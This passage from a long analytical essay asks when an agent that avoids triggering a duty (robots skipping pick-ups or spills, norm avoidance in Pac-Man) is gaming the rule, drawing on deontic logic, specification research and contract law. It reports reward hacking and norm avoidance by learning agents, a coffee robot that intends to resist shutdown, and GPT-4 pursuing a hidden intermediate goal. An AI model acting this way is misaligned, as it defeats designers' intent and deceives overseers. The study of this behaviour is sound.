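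Traffic rules have the same structure. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) gives the example of a car that must not proceed at a red light but may turn right if it is safe. Neufeld writes such permissions as explicit exceptions and argues that temporal logic is better suited to simple safety constraints than to legal or ethical norms.

### Duties that arise after something has gone wrong

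Some conditional duties concern situations that shouldn't arise at all. Roderick Chisholm was among the first philosophers to discuss them, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox*. In Chisholm's example, a man ought to go and help his neighbours. He ought to tell them he is coming if he goes, and ought not to tell them if he doesn't. In Parent's ranking, the best outcome is that he goes and tells them, and the worst is that he tells them and stays at home. If he stays at home, it is best to say nothing, even though telling them is part of the best outcome.

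A conditional duty is a poor guide to what someone wants in general. Many hospitals have a procedure for needle injuries, but that doesn't mean they want more injuries.

Prakken and Sergot, in *Dyadic Deontic Logic and Contrary-to-Duty Obligations*, give an example closer to the response formula. The regulations for a holiday cottage include three rules:

1. There must be no fence.
2. If there is a fence, it must be white.
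3. If the cottage is by the sea, there may be a fence.

The second rule is a contrary-to-duty obligation. Away from the sea, having no fence is best, a white fence is second best and a fence of another colour is worst. An owner who complies with the second rule by having no fence hasn't found a loophole, because the first rule requires having no fence.

The owner of a white fence away from the sea obeys the second rule but violates the first and, as Prakken and Sergot point out, still has to pay any fine for doing so. A reviewer who had only the second rule would give this owner the same mark as a neighbour without a fence. When the trigger is unwanted, the formula is therefore too lenient towards agents that trigger the duty and then respond. For example, the spill robot satisfies G(enter spill → F wash) even if it drives through every spill, as long as it washes each time.

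A fence by the sea violates no rule, because the third rule makes an exception to the first. So the ranking can change with the circumstances, and the reviewer has to ask about them. The designer of a spill robot may want it to stay out of spills except when an injured worker is lying in one.

Prakken and Sergot explain contrary-to-duty obligations in terms of what an agent treats as settled. Someone choosing a colour for a fence takes the fence for granted, but the rule against fences still applies. Likewise, a reviewer who starts the robot in the middle of a spill takes the spill for granted and tests only whether the robot washes. Passing this test is no reason to approve of a robot that drove into the spill by itself.

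They also discuss how far other rules constrain the response. Suppose a code forbids killing and forbids offering cigarettes, but adds that anyone who kills must first offer the victim a cigarette. On one reading the code is consistent, because a killing is already far from ideal and the code may have separate rules for it. On another, the duty to offer a cigarette must keep the situation as close to the ideal as possible, so it conflicts with the ban on offering them. A similar question arises when a robot washes off chemicals into a drinking-water tank. Most designers would presumably want the rule about the tank to still apply.

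### What the "ought" applies to

The sentence "if the robot picks up a parcel, it ought to deliver it" is ambiguous in a way that philosophers have debated at length:

- With wide scope, the "ought" applies to the whole conditional: it ought to be the case that if the robot picks up a parcel, it delivers it.
- With narrow scope, the "ought" applies only to the second half: if the robot picks up a parcel, then it has a duty to deliver it.

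A robot that picks nothing up complies with its duty under the wide reading, but under the narrow reading it has no such duty.

The debate is mostly about rationality. Suppose a woman believes that she ought to exercise but doesn't intend to. John Broome holds that the requirement she violates has wide scope. It forbids having the belief without the intention, so she can satisfy it by forming the intention or by giving up the belief. Kolodny (2005), in *Why be rational?*, denies that all rational requirements have wide scope. He also sees a problem in assuming that people have reasons to comply with rational requirements. If they do, and a requirement has narrow scope, then merely believing that one ought to do something would create a reason to do it, however foolish the belief. Philosophers call this "bootstrapping".

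Critics of the wide reading object that it treats the two ways of complying as equally good. It seems wrong for the woman to escape the requirement by talking herself out of a belief she has good evidence for. Defenders reply that the requirement forbids only the combination, and that one way of complying can still be worse for a separate reason, which here is her evidence that exercise is good for her.

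This reply fits the response formula well. The formula rules out a trigger without a response, and one way of avoiding that combination may be better than the other because the designer ranks it higher. The narrow reading wouldn't show that the idle warehouse robot is at fault, because "if it picks up a parcel, it has a duty to deliver it" doesn't imply that it should pick one up.

The two cases also differ in timing. The woman can give up her belief at any moment, but the robot can't undo a pick-up. Once it has picked up a parcel, it can satisfy the formula only by delivering it, so both readings require the same thing. The readings describe the robot differently only before the pick-up, when its idleness isn't a violation under either.

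### Whether less vacuous systems are closer to the intent

A reviewer might hope to infer the designer's wishes from the formula, since designers who include a response in a rule presumably expect it to matter. Bloem, Chockler and colleagues, whose work Kress-Gazit and Torfah discuss, conjecture that a system satisfying its specification non-vacuously is likely closer to what the user intended. They built this idea into a program that constructs controllers from formulas.

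Kress-Gazit and Torfah use the example of arbiters, devices that decide which of two processes may use a shared resource. The specification requires that every request eventually receive a grant and that the arbiter never grant both processes access at once. They compare two arbiters that satisfy it. One grants access when a process requests it, while the other ignores requests and alternates between the two processes forever. In their view, a human observer can clearly tell that the user wanted the first.

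To test the conjecture, Bloem and colleagues took complete specifications of three arbiters and deleted some of the requirements. They then had the program construct less and less vacuous arbiters from what remained. In all three cases, after one to four rounds, the program produced an arbiter that also met the deleted requirements. They stress that this is not guaranteed, and they had no industrial users to ask about their intentions.

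These experiments don't include antecedent avoidance, in which an agent prevents the request and so never has to respond. The requests came from outside, so no arbiter could prevent them. The vacuous arbiters instead gave grants that nobody had asked for, which made it irrelevant whether a request had been made.

When the agent controls the trigger, non-vacuity requires at least one possible run on which the trigger occurs and the response is needed. This requirement helps with the warehouse robot, but the robot could meet it by picking up a single parcel in a single possible run. Bloem and colleagues also rank one system as less vacuous than another if the first needs the response in every external circumstance where the second does, and in some others. This ranking favours warehouse robots that pick up parcels in more circumstances.

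Among spill robots, the conjecture favours those that enter spills under more circumstances and then wash. With the stop button, it rules out a robot that makes pressing impossible, but it also favours one that gets people to press more often. The conjecture is plausible when the designer wants the trigger to occur, or when the system can't influence the request. For hazards it leads to the wrong choice, so a reviewer has to know the designer's ranking before applying the conjecture.

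Strengthening the formula without knowing the ranking can also go wrong. Kress-Gazit and Torfah suggest that replacing the conditional in the arbiter's rule with "if and only if" would make the intended arbiter more likely. Taken literally, the new rule is G(request ↔ F grant), which no arbiter can satisfy if processes are free to choose when they make requests. A step without a request would forbid all later grants, but a request at the next step would require one. The change also wouldn't expose avoidance, because a robot that never picks up and never delivers satisfies G(pick up ↔ F deliver).

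### Finding out what the designer wants

The designer's wishes may appear in requirement documents. The most useful parts are often neighbouring rules, such as the cottage's ban on fences or the merchant's rule against dangerous areas. A statement of purpose also helps. If the first hospital's documents list "collect blood samples" among the robot's tasks, the reviewer has good evidence that the robot should enter the laboratory.

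The absence of a ban is weak evidence that the designer wants the trigger, since people often leave out what they consider obvious. Documents may also be out of date, and designers seldom write down how much risk of failure they would accept.

Demonstrations can fill some of these gaps. If an employee steers the robot through twenty shifts with samples waiting and collects them every time, the trigger is probably wanted. If the employee passes the laboratory door every time, it probably isn't. As with the robot's own behavior, only shifts with samples waiting count as evidence.

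What people do also depends on their own abilities. A person who successfully delivers 99% of the heavy parcels they pick up will keep picking them up, but might not want a robot that delivers only 60% to do the same. Careful demonstrators rarely leave a trigger unanswered, so their behaviour gives little indication of how bad they think such a failure would be.

Another method, inverse reward design, treats the reward or rule that a designer wrote as evidence about the designer's wishes rather than as a full statement of them. It assumes that the designer chose the rule because it led to good behaviour in the situations the designer had in mind. Suppose that before seeing the formula, a reviewer considers it equally likely that a hospital wants the robot in the laboratory or out of it. Suppose also that 80% of designers who want it to enter would write only the response formula, compared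 with 20% of those who want it to stay out, because most of the latter would add a ban. After seeing the formula without a ban, the reviewer should put the probability that the hospital wants the robot to enter at

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

The result depends entirely on the assumed percentages. If both kinds of designer were equally likely to write the formula alone, the probability would stay at 0.5. The situations the designer had in mind also matter. If the designer tested the rule only in a simulation that always started the robot inside the laboratory, the rule would have worked equally well under either wish, so its success would not show which one the designer had.

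Asking the designer directly is usually more reliable, provided the questions are concrete. Kress-Gazit and Torfah describe tools that find the choices a specification leaves open. One changes a single output in one state of the finished system and checks whether the specification still holds. If it does, the specification didn't determine that output. Another, called a skeleton, marks each output in each state as true, false or open. For one arbiter, the skeleton shows that the program, not the specification, determined which process goes first when both make requests at once.

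A skeleton for the warehouse robot would mark "pick up" as open whenever a parcel is waiting and the robot is able to deliver it. The reviewer can turn such an open choice into pairs of runs and ask which run the designer prefers:

1. Show two runs with the same parcel on the dock. In one the robot leaves it there, and in the other it picks the parcel up and delivers it. The answer separates wanted from unwanted triggers.
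2. Show the run in which the robot leaves the parcel next to one in which it picks the parcel up and loses it. If the designer prefers the second or sees no difference, the formula itself is wrong.
3. Ask what success rate the robot would need before the designer wanted it to pick up the parcel.
4. Show runs that end in the same way but differ in how the robot prevented or provoked the trigger.

The runs in a pair should otherwise be as similar as possible. If the robot also finishes earlier in one of them, the designer may be choosing the shorter shift. Even when the runs are well matched, a recording of a crushed parcel may make a stronger impression than one of a parcel left on the dock, so the designer should also be asked to compare totals of delivered, lost and waiting parcels over a hundred shifts.

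The reviewer should record the answers before the designer sees the trained agent. After seeing it, a designer under pressure to deliver a working system may decide that the parcels weren't so important. Some wishes become clear only when people see an agent do something unexpected, and in those cases the record should show that the answer came later.

There may also be more than one person to ask. If everyone ranks the unanswered trigger last, a majority vote between the other two outcomes gives a consistent ranking, apart from ties. If the ranking also distinguishes several ways of preventing the trigger, majority preferences may form a cycle, with the first option preferred to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first. Parent mentions such cycles as a reason why a set of options may have no best member. One remedy in the survey treats all options in the cycle as equally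 good, which avoids the contradiction but gives the reviewer no ranking to apply. If a hospital's laboratory director wants the robot to fetch samples and its safety officer wants it kept out, the hospital has to decide whose ranking counts before anyone can call the robot's avoidance gaming.

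## Deciding whether an avoided duty counts as gaming

Once a hospital has decided whether it wants its robot in the laboratory, a reviewer knows both what the robot did and what the hospital wanted. A definition would help the reviewer judge from these facts whether the robot gamed the norm. *Norm Avoidance and Reinforcement Learning* (Alcaraz, Neufeld and colleagues, 2025) took a step towards one. It uses the term "norm avoidance" for cases where a learning agent keeps to the letter of a norm while getting around its purpose. Alcaraz's doctoral thesis, *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), gives a preliminary definition and compares three methods of preventing such behaviour.

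This work is about agents that trigger an exception to a rule, whereas the idle warehouse robot prevents the event that would trigger its duty. Some of the ideas also apply to prevented triggers, but the definition applies only if the reviewer also knows how the designer ranks the outcomes.

### Switching off a norm

Alcaraz says that when an exception to a norm applies, it defeats the norm, so the norm no longer holds. In an example that goes back to Neufeld and colleagues, a "vegan" Pac-Man must not eat ghosts, but it may eat an orange ghost next to it to protect itself. Eating ghosts earns points, so Pac-Man can gain by seeking out orange ones, although the exception exists only as a last resort.

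The thesis distinguishes non-compliance from violation. Pac-Man fails to comply with its norm whenever it eats a ghost, but it violates the norm only if no exception applies. An agent that keeps running into orange ghosts and eating them commits no violations, even though it often fails to comply.

A second example comes from the COVID-19 lockdowns, when dog adoptions rose around the world. Alcaraz attributes part of the rise to people trying to get around the restrictions on going outside. Someone who adopts a dog for this purpose obeys the rules but not their spirit. Alcaraz sees nothing wrong with the walks if the person already had the dog or wanted one anyway.

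Norm avoidance resembles reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward but does badly at what the designer wanted. According to the thesis, a norm avoider, unlike a reward hacker, accomplishes its task, though in an unintended way. By that standard, the idle warehouse robot is closer to a reward hacker, because the parcels stay on the dock.

### The definition and its two excuses

The definition applies to a single step of a run. A step is norm-avoidant if an exception has defeated the norm, the agent does not comply with it, and the agent has no excuse. Alcaraz recognises two excuses:

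1. Something outside the agent defeated the norm, and no route to the agent's goal complies with it.
2. The norm was defeated on a fully compliant route to one of the agent's goals, and no other compliant route would have left the norm in force.

One excuse must be enough, because an agent with only one is acceptable in two of the thesis's test cases. Taken literally, though, the thesis's wording requires both.

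To apply the first excuse, a reviewer needs to know who defeated the norm. Under the thesis's test, an agent becomes responsible if and only if it takes an action when another available action would have made the defeat less likely. Once responsible, it remains so for the rest of the run.

The agent learns how likely each action is to lead to a defeat in much the same way as it learns about rewards, but it doesn't add up the signals it receives over time. It gets the signal "norm defeated" at every step while the exception lasts, so adding up these signals would make the longer of two routes look worse even if the norm is defeated on both.

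The estimate also assumes that the agent will do its best to keep the norm in force from the next step on. Suppose a tram may exceed the speed limit only when it is late. Waiting one more minute at a stop doesn't make the tram responsible for being late if it can still leave on time. It becomes responsible at the step that makes lateness more likely even if it does everything right afterwards.

Both excuses also refer to the agent's goals, which the designer sets by labeling states in which an important task is complete. If the designer forgets to label the states that complete a legitimate task, an agent that defeats a norm to complete that task has no excuse.

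### Six test cases and three methods

Alcaraz tests the methods on six small cases:

1. A car may drive on the pavement only if the road is completely blocked. The road is blocked and there is no way around, so the car should use the pavement.
2. The road is blocked, but there is a longer way around. The car should take it.
3. An energy controller may buy from the national grid only if it has drawn less than the optimal amount from a shared pool. By drawing slightly too little, it could buy cheap energy and store it until prices rise. It should draw the optimal amount and give up the purchase.
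4. The controller draws less because it shares energy with its neighbours, which is a goal in its own right. It should share the energy, and it may then buy some.
5. A tram could wait at a stop to collect more passengers and then speed because it is late. It should leave on time.
6. The stop is very busy, and serving the extra passengers is a goal in its own right. The tram should wait, keep to the speed limit, and make up the time with a shorter stop later.

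The cases differ in whether the agent itself defeated the norm, whether it could reach its goal while complying, and whether a second goal requires defeating the norm. That gives eight combinations, but Alcaraz drops two of them because an agent can't defeat a norm to reach a second goal if something else has already defeated it.

All three methods use a strict order of priorities, in which a lower priority matters only when the higher ones are tied:

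| Priority | Lex | Lex-C |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | fewest violations | fewest violations |
| 2 | least non-compliance with norms the agent itself defeated | same as Lex |
| 3 | highest reward | most goals reached |
| 4 | – | least non-compliance with any norm |
| 5 | – | highest reward |

The third method, Lex-O, has the same priorities as Lex-C but adds an exemption to the second priority, which is in effect the second excuse. It ignores non-compliance if the agent had earlier taken the best route to a goal, kept violations to a minimum, and could expect to comply on that route with any norm it had defeated.

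The results are as follows, with an agent that simply maximises its reward for comparison:

| Case | Reward only | Lex | Lex-C | Lex-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Blocked road, no detour | correct | correct | correct | correct |
| 2. Blocked road, detour | wrong | wrong | correct | correct |
| 3. Drawing too little energy | wrong | correct | correct | correct |
| 4. Sharing energy | wrong | wrong | wrong | correct |
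| 5. Late tram | wrong | correct | correct | correct |
| 6. Late tram, busy stop | wrong | correct | correct | correct |

Lex fails in the second case because the car didn't block the road. Driving on the pavement then doesn't count as a violation, or as failing to comply with a norm that the car itself defeated. Only the reward determines the choice, so the car takes the pavement. Lex-C puts compliance before reward, so the car takes the detour.

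In the fourth case, the controller shares the energy under both Lex and Lex-C but then won't buy any, because it defeated the norm by sharing and both methods count a purchase against it. With the exemption in Lex-O, the controller can buy.

Alcaraz adds that anyone who disagrees with the verdict on the fourth case can use Lex-C, which would then be right in all six cases. The better method therefore depends on whether the designer minds an agent profiting from its own generosity.

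The tests show that the methods do roughly what the definition requires, but they are weak evidence that the definition matches what designers want. The cases are tiny worlds without randomness, and the correct answers come from the thesis itself. In a world with randomness, a strict priority order could also produce the self-driving car that never leaves the garage. To avoid this, Alcaraz suggests allowing some tolerance at each priority. Unlike the other two methods, Lex doesn't need goal labels, which is a practical advantage.

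### From triggered exceptions to prevented triggers

The thesis distinguishes a norm with an exception from a norm whose condition doesn't hold. The warehouse robot's duty to deliver is "defeated" if the robot has picked up a parcel but an exception frees it from delivering, and "non-activated" if the robot hasn't picked anything up. The definition of norm avoidance covers only defeated norms, so a robot that leaves every parcel on the dock never commits it.

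A reviewer could try to get around this by rewriting the condition as an exception. "If you pick up the parcel, deliver it" becomes "deliver the parcel, unless you haven't picked it up". Both versions forbid the same thing, namely a pick-up without a delivery. But now a robot that leaves the parcel on the dock brings about an exception, and the definition applies:

1. The exception defeats the norm, because the robot hasn't picked up the parcel.
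2. The robot doesn't comply, because it makes no delivery.
3. The robot is responsible, because picking up the parcel would have prevented the defeat.
4. It has no excuse, because it could have delivered the parcel and still reached its charging station, its only labelled goal.

The verdict is norm avoidance, which is right if the designer wants deliveries.

The spill robot's rule becomes "wash, unless you haven't entered a spill". Suppose its only labelled goal is the far end of the corridor, and it drives around a spill to get there. The exception applies, so the robot doesn't wash. It is responsible for this because it could have driven into the spill. It also has no excuse, because it could have driven through the spill, washed, and still reached the far end. The definition therefore counts this robot as gaming too, even though most designers would want it to avoid the spill.

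The rewriting causes the error because it makes washing the normal requirement and a clean robot the exception. When a designer writes "don't eat ghosts, unless an orange one is next to you", the main clause is good evidence of what the designer prefers. A response formula has no such main clause, so a reviewer may rewrite it this way only after learning that the designer wants the trigger.

Goal labels can supply the missing information. If the designer labels "far end reached without touching chemicals" as a goal, only a robot that goes around the spill can achieve it, and the robot has a legitimate reason for avoiding the trigger. But the label only restates the designer's ranking. Labels also work poorly for triggers that the agent should leave alone. If a shift ends without anyone pressing the stop button, a label on the final state can't distinguish between nobody needing to press it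 and the robot staying out of reach.

Even for exceptions, the main clause doesn't always show what the designer wants. Some exceptions release the agent from a norm completely, such as one that lets the owner of a cottage by the sea have a fence. Others only allow something that is still undesirable. Alcaraz lists telling the two kinds apart as an open problem and doubts that a program can do it without more expert knowledge than these methods use.

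### How much responsibility is enough

The test of responsibility is easier to apply to a prevented trigger than the rest of the definition is. The reviewer asks whether another available action would have made the trigger more likely. The reviewer doesn't need the designer's ranking to answer this, because the question concerns only what the agent caused.

However, it is very strict as a yes-or-no test. Suppose a warehouse robot can wait at dock A, where it has a 30% chance of getting a parcel before the shift ends, or at dock B, where the chance is 28%. If it waits at B and no parcel comes, it is responsible for the missing pick-up, just as it would be if it had driven past forty parcels. The same problem arises in Vegan Pac-Man, where the maze is full of moving ghosts and almost every step slightly changes the chance of meeting an orange one. A trained agent also has only estimates of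 these chances, so a small error could decide whether it counts as responsible.

A measure with degrees avoids this. Halpern (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, written with Max Kleiman-Weiner, compares an action with each alternative in two respects: how much less likely the alternative would have made the outcome, and how much more it would have cost. The degree of blameworthiness relative to one alternative is

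(reduction in probability) × (N − extra cost) / N

The overall degree is the highest value across all alternatives. N is larger than the cost of any action, and a larger N makes cost matter less. The second factor is 1 if the alternative costs no more than the action taken.

The robot at dock B had a 72% chance of no pick-up, compared with 70% at dock A, so the degree is 0.02 if both docks cost the same. The degree is 1 for a robot that leaves a parcel it could certainly have picked up. If picking up the parcel would have cost 20 units more than leaving it, and N is 100, the degree falls to 0.8.

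The cost factor explains why people rarely blame someone for refusing a huge sacrifice. In one of the paper's examples, Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life. Tom's death depended entirely on Bob's choice, but with a suitable N, Bob's degree of blameworthiness is close to 0. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner call the weight of the cost somewhat subjective, so a reviewer should ask the designer how much battery or time a pick-up is worth.

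Blame in this account is also specific to an outcome. In another example, six people are about to die. Pulling a lever doesn't help five of them, but it reduces the sixth person's risk of death from certainty to 20%. Someone who leaves the lever alone bears no blame for the first five deaths and, if pulling it has no downside, a degree of blame of 0.8 for the sixth. This is another reason to treat light and heavy parcels separately, since parcels too heavy for any robot could otherwise count against a robot that left them on the dock.

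The spill robot that drives around a spill also has a high degree for the outcome "never entered the spill". The formula gives the same number whether that outcome is good or bad. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner assume the outcome is bad when they interpret the number as blame, so the reviewer needs to know whether the designer considers it bad before interpreting it that way.

Both measures can also miss avoidance that involves several agents. Alcaraz points out that two agents could defeat each other's norms, and that the methods in the thesis don't cover this. For example, two warehouse robots could each push the other's parcels out of reach. If a reviewer examined each robot only for its own missing pick-ups, they would seem to have an outside cause in both cases. The reviewer should also ask whether the robots together could have made the pick-ups more likely.

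### Testing an agent for a purpose

Whether the lockdown dog is a problem depends on why its owner adopted it. People can say they always wanted a dog, and a law against adopting one would hurt those who really did, so Alcaraz considers norm avoidance difficult or impossible to prevent in humans. Alcaraz argues that artificial agents "cannot have insincere or instrumental intentions" and have no rights that a strict rule would infringe, so they should behave ideally and not merely permissibly.

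Within the thesis's methods, it makes sense that an agent can't be insincere, because the designer labels the goals and the agent never reports its reasons, so it has no opportunity to lie about them. The claim about instrumental intentions, meaning intentions to do one thing as a means to another, is harder to defend because it conflicts with formal accounts of intention that apply to machines.

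Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner give a rough version of such an account, in which an agent intends an outcome of its action if it would not have taken the action had the action made no difference to that outcome. Ward and colleagues, whose video game coin test came up earlier, build on this. They say an agent intends an outcome if some other action would be just as good for the agent once that other action was guaranteed to bring about the same outcome.

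Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. If he were sure to get the money anyway, he would no longer want to start the fire, so he intended to get the money. If the car were sure to be destroyed anyway, he would still want to start the fire, so he didn't intend to destroy the car.

The same reasoning applies to means. Ward and colleagues describe a coffee-fetching robot that intends to get the beans, operate the machine and resist being switched off, because it could skip any of these steps if the result were guaranteed. A reviewer could test vegan Pac-Man the same way by letting it eat any ghost without penalty. If it then stopped favouring orange ghosts, it had been seeking them out for the exception.

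Ward and colleagues also found signs of instrumental intentions in the language model GPT-4. They told it to get a user to say "banana", and added that the user would do so only after saying "monkey". GPT-4's written reasoning listed "monkey" as the first step, while its message to the user suggested cereal with fruit and didn't mention the goal. This shows that a system can pursue an intermediate aim while telling someone something else, but not that the model formed a hidden purpose by itself, since the researchers had assigned the goal.

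The definitions can disagree when an agent has several reasons. Suppose a dog's company is worth 3 to its owner, being allowed outside is also worth 3, and the trouble of keeping the dog costs 1. Adopting is then worth 5, and not adopting is worth 0:

| What she gets without a dog | Value of not adopting | Value of adopting | Would she adopt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0 | 5 | yes |
| walks | 3 | 5 | yes |
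| company | 3 | 5 | yes |
| walks and company | 6 | 5 | no |

Under the rough test, the woman didn't intend to get the walks, because she would have adopted the dog even if that didn't affect whether she could go outside. Ward and colleagues let several outcomes together count as one reason. Under their version, she intended both outcomes, because guaranteeing both is the smallest change that would stop her from adopting. Alcaraz would presumably agree with the rough test, because the woman would have wanted the dog anyway.

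A reviewer who wants to know whether an agent avoided a trigger on purpose must decide whether to ask if avoiding the trigger was one of the agent's reasons, or if the agent would have acted differently without that reason. If a robot drives around the dock both to avoid losing parcels and to save time, removing the risk of losses may not change its route, even if that risk was one of its reasons.

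The definitions can also give different results for outcomes that the agent can't influence. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's full definition of intending a specific outcome requires that outcome to be the best one possible for the agent. Ward and colleagues criticise this with the example of a system that recommends videos to maximise watch time. Sometimes a user falls asleep with the app running, which gives the system a very high reward. On the older definition, the system intends only this outcome, although it can't put anyone to sleep. Likewise, a warehouse robot that gained most from days without parcels could "intend" that nobody send any. Ward and colleagues avoid this by requiring that the agent's decision cause the outcome, as the agent understands its situation.

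### When the test itself changes the agent's behaviour

Ward and colleagues also ran the behavioural test from the coin example on GPT-4 by telling it that an outcome was already guaranteed. In one trial, a user told GPT-4 that they might be having a heart attack and asked whether to chew aspirin. GPT-4 urged the user to call for help. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. Ward and colleagues take this change as evidence that GPT-4 had intended to get the user to seek help.

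Another trial shows how the test can go wrong. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied mechanically, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make the explosive, because it stopped helping once the user already knew how. Ward and colleagues offer two other explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the text was about until the user named the explosive, or the name may have made it give more weight to avoiding harm. They think the original act may still have been intentional if the second explanation is right.

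The added sentence guaranteed an outcome, but it also gave GPT-4 new information. A reviewer who cleans up a spill to see whether a robot changes its route could make the same mistake, because the clean floor may also look different on the robot's camera or be less slippery.

A control trial can help the reviewer decide whether an avoided duty counts as gaming. In the "banana" test, Ward and colleagues also had the user say "apple", which changed the conversation without achieving the goal, and GPT-4 kept steering the user towards "banana". For the spill robot, the reviewer could replace the chemicals with a harmless puddle that looks the same and tell the robot, through its usual sensors, that no spill is present. If the robot still takes the detour, it may be responding to the puddle's appearance.

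These trials with GPT-4 are individual demonstrations, so they don't show how often the method gives the right answer. The method also requires the reviewer and the agent to have similar causal models, which is easier to check in a small simulated world than in a language model.

### Gaming without a purpose

In ordinary language, "gaming" suggests a purpose. People wouldn't normally say that an employee who misunderstood a rule was gaming it, even if the misunderstanding was convenient. If gaming required a purpose, a reviewer would have to test for one before reaching a verdict.

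But a purpose is not enough to make avoidance gaming. A robot that drives around spills on purpose does what its designer wants.

Requiring a purpose would also excuse many agents that defeat their designer's aim. Most of the FrozenLake agents that Bacchiani trained with the satisfaction reward avoided "act", although the route through it earned just as much. Because that route was equally good, these agents did not intend to miss "act" under the definition by Ward and colleagues. But if "act" had been a pick-up that the designer wanted, the parcels would still have remained on the dock.

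Trained habits raise the same problem. Training may have steered a robot away from the dock because early pick-ups went badly, and the robot may now follow the same route whatever happens there. If it doesn't respond when a reviewer changes its surroundings, the behavioural test will show no intention. A definition of gaming that required intention would then exclude the agents that adapt least.

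Even without the requirement of purpose, the test of responsibility keeps some disappointing outcomes from counting as gaming. A robot with a broken gripper can't pick up parcels whatever it does, so it isn't responsible for the missing trigger. The same is true of a robot at an empty dock.

For these reasons, it makes sense to call avoidance gaming if the agent could have made the trigger more likely and its failure to do so defeated what the designer wanted from the rule. The agent's purpose is a separate finding:

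| | Designer's aim defeated | Designer's aim respected |
|---|---|---|
| Avoided on purpose | gaming: a robot leaves parcels because losing one costs it reward | not gaming: a robot drives around a spill to stay clean |
| Avoided without a purpose | gaming: a robot's habitual route bypasses the dock | not gaming: a robot's habitual route happens to bypass a spill |

The definition in the thesis mostly follows the same approach. Alcaraz speaks of "legitimate intentions" when explaining it, but the definition itself refers only to causes, routes and labelled goals. Lex-O therefore lets the energy controller buy energy after sharing some with its neighbours, without checking whether it shared to help them or to get permission to buy. The motive may not matter if the designer wants the neighbours to have the energy. But if the controller can share without giving anything up whenever it wants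 to buy, the label gives it an excuse for every purchase.

The argument that machines have no rights also supports leaving purpose out of the test. A wrong verdict in court harms the person punished, which is a reason to demand proof of intent. A reviewer's decision to reject a trained policy mainly leads to retraining and lost performance. But because a verdict of gaming doesn't require proof of intent, it is not enough to accuse the agent or the company that trained it of dishonesty.

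The agent's purpose still matters for predicting what it will do next. If a robot avoids the dock because losing a parcel reduces its reward, blocking its route past the dock may lead it to avoid picking up parcels in another way, such as letting its battery run down. If it avoids the dock only out of habit, the new route may take it there, and it might pick up parcels as intended. A reviewer who can test for a purpose should therefore report the result alongside the verdict and describe how the test changed the robot's surroundings.

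## How courts and public bodies treat a party that prevents its own duty

People and organisations also avoid duties by preventing the events that would trigger them. In contract law, the duty is often a payment. A contract may require the buyer to pay only if some event occurs, and sometimes the buyer can prevent it. Lawyers call such an event a condition. Open Casebook's *Breach* reproduces the standard American definition, under which a condition is an uncertain event that must occur before performance becomes due, unless something excuses its absence.

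The condition is therefore the trigger, and the payment is the response. A buyer who blocks the condition and pays nothing has followed the rule "if the condition occurs, pay". American and English law both give the seller a claim if the buyer promised not to block the condition, but they differ on what the buyer owes.

### The digging machine that never had its trial

In 1876, the Scottish railway contractor John Mackay agreed to buy a steam digging machine for £1,115. He could return it if it failed to dig and load 350 cubic yards of clay in a ten-hour day on a properly prepared face at his Carfin cutting. The makers repeatedly asked him to prepare the face, but he never did, so the trial never took place and he refused to pay. In *Dick & Stevenson v. Mackay* (1881), usually called *Mackay v Dick*, the House of Lords upheld an order that he pay the full price.

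Lord Blackburn reasoned that when two parties agree to something that requires both of them to act, each also agrees to do its own part, even if the contract doesn't mention it. Mackay therefore had a duty to prepare the face. Blackburn traced this principle to an English case of 1469, in which a Norwich brazier had undertaken to recast the great bell of Mildenhall. The brazier argued in his defence that nobody had weighed the bell or put it in the fire. The judges agreed that he was responsible for putting it in the fire, at least.

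Blackburn also read the contract as requiring Mackay to keep and pay for the machine unless it failed a fair test. "Pay unless it fails" and "pay if it passes" give the same result after any completed test. Without a test, Mackay owes the price under the first wording and nothing under the second.

Lord Watson instead treated the condition as fulfilled because Mackay had prevented it from being met. Later courts argued about this idea under the name "deemed fulfilment".

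Mackay had to pay for the machine even though nobody knew whether it would have met the condition. He argued that its failures elsewhere showed that it couldn't have, but the judges refused to consider this because he hadn't raised it properly in the lower courts.

### The American prevention doctrine

American courts often rely on the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an unofficial but influential summary of the law. The California Court of Appeal quoted section 245 of the Restatement in *Jacobs v Tenneco West Inc* (1986). Under that section, if a party breaks a contract by failing to do something, and the failure contributes materially to a condition of that party's own duty not being met, the party can't use the unmet condition as a reason not to perform.

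Section 245 applies only if the party broke the contract, so a buyer who was free to let the condition fail owes nothing under it. The breach must also have contributed materially to the condition's failure. Section 295 of the first Restatement, which section 245 replaced, required that the condition would have occurred without the interference. The newer requirement is weaker, which helps when the interference has made it impossible to find out what would have happened. It presumably still excludes trivial contributions, such as the robot's waiting at a dock where it was two percentage points less likely to get a parcel.

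In *Jacobs*, the missing condition was approval by Tenneco's board. The court rejected Tenneco's argument that it bore the burden of proof on this approval only if the plaintiffs first showed that its officers had knowingly acted in bad faith. As with the definition of gaming in the previous section, a claimant can establish much of its case without proving purpose.

New York courts treat the prevention doctrine as a variant of the duty of good faith that the law reads into contracts, and apply it only where it fits what the parties intended (*Thor Props., LLC v Chetrit Group LLC*). So the same act of prevention can have different consequences under different contracts.

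### The deposits that never fell due

Because *Mackay v Dick* was a Scottish case, English lawyers long disagreed about whether Lord Watson's approach was also part of English law. In *King Crude Carriers SA and others v Ridgebury November LLC and others* (2025), the UK Supreme Court decided that it was not.

The buyers agreed to buy three tankers and deposit 10% of the price with a third party. According to the UK Supreme Court's outline of the facts, they had to pay within three banking days after the third party confirmed that the deposit accounts were open. Both sides had promised to supply documents for opening the accounts. The buyers broke this promise, so the accounts never opened. The sellers ended the contracts and claimed the deposits anyway.

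The duty to pay would be written as the response formula G(accounts open → F deposit), with a deadline of three banking days. The buyers never violated this formula because the accounts never opened, but they did violate the separate rule about documents.

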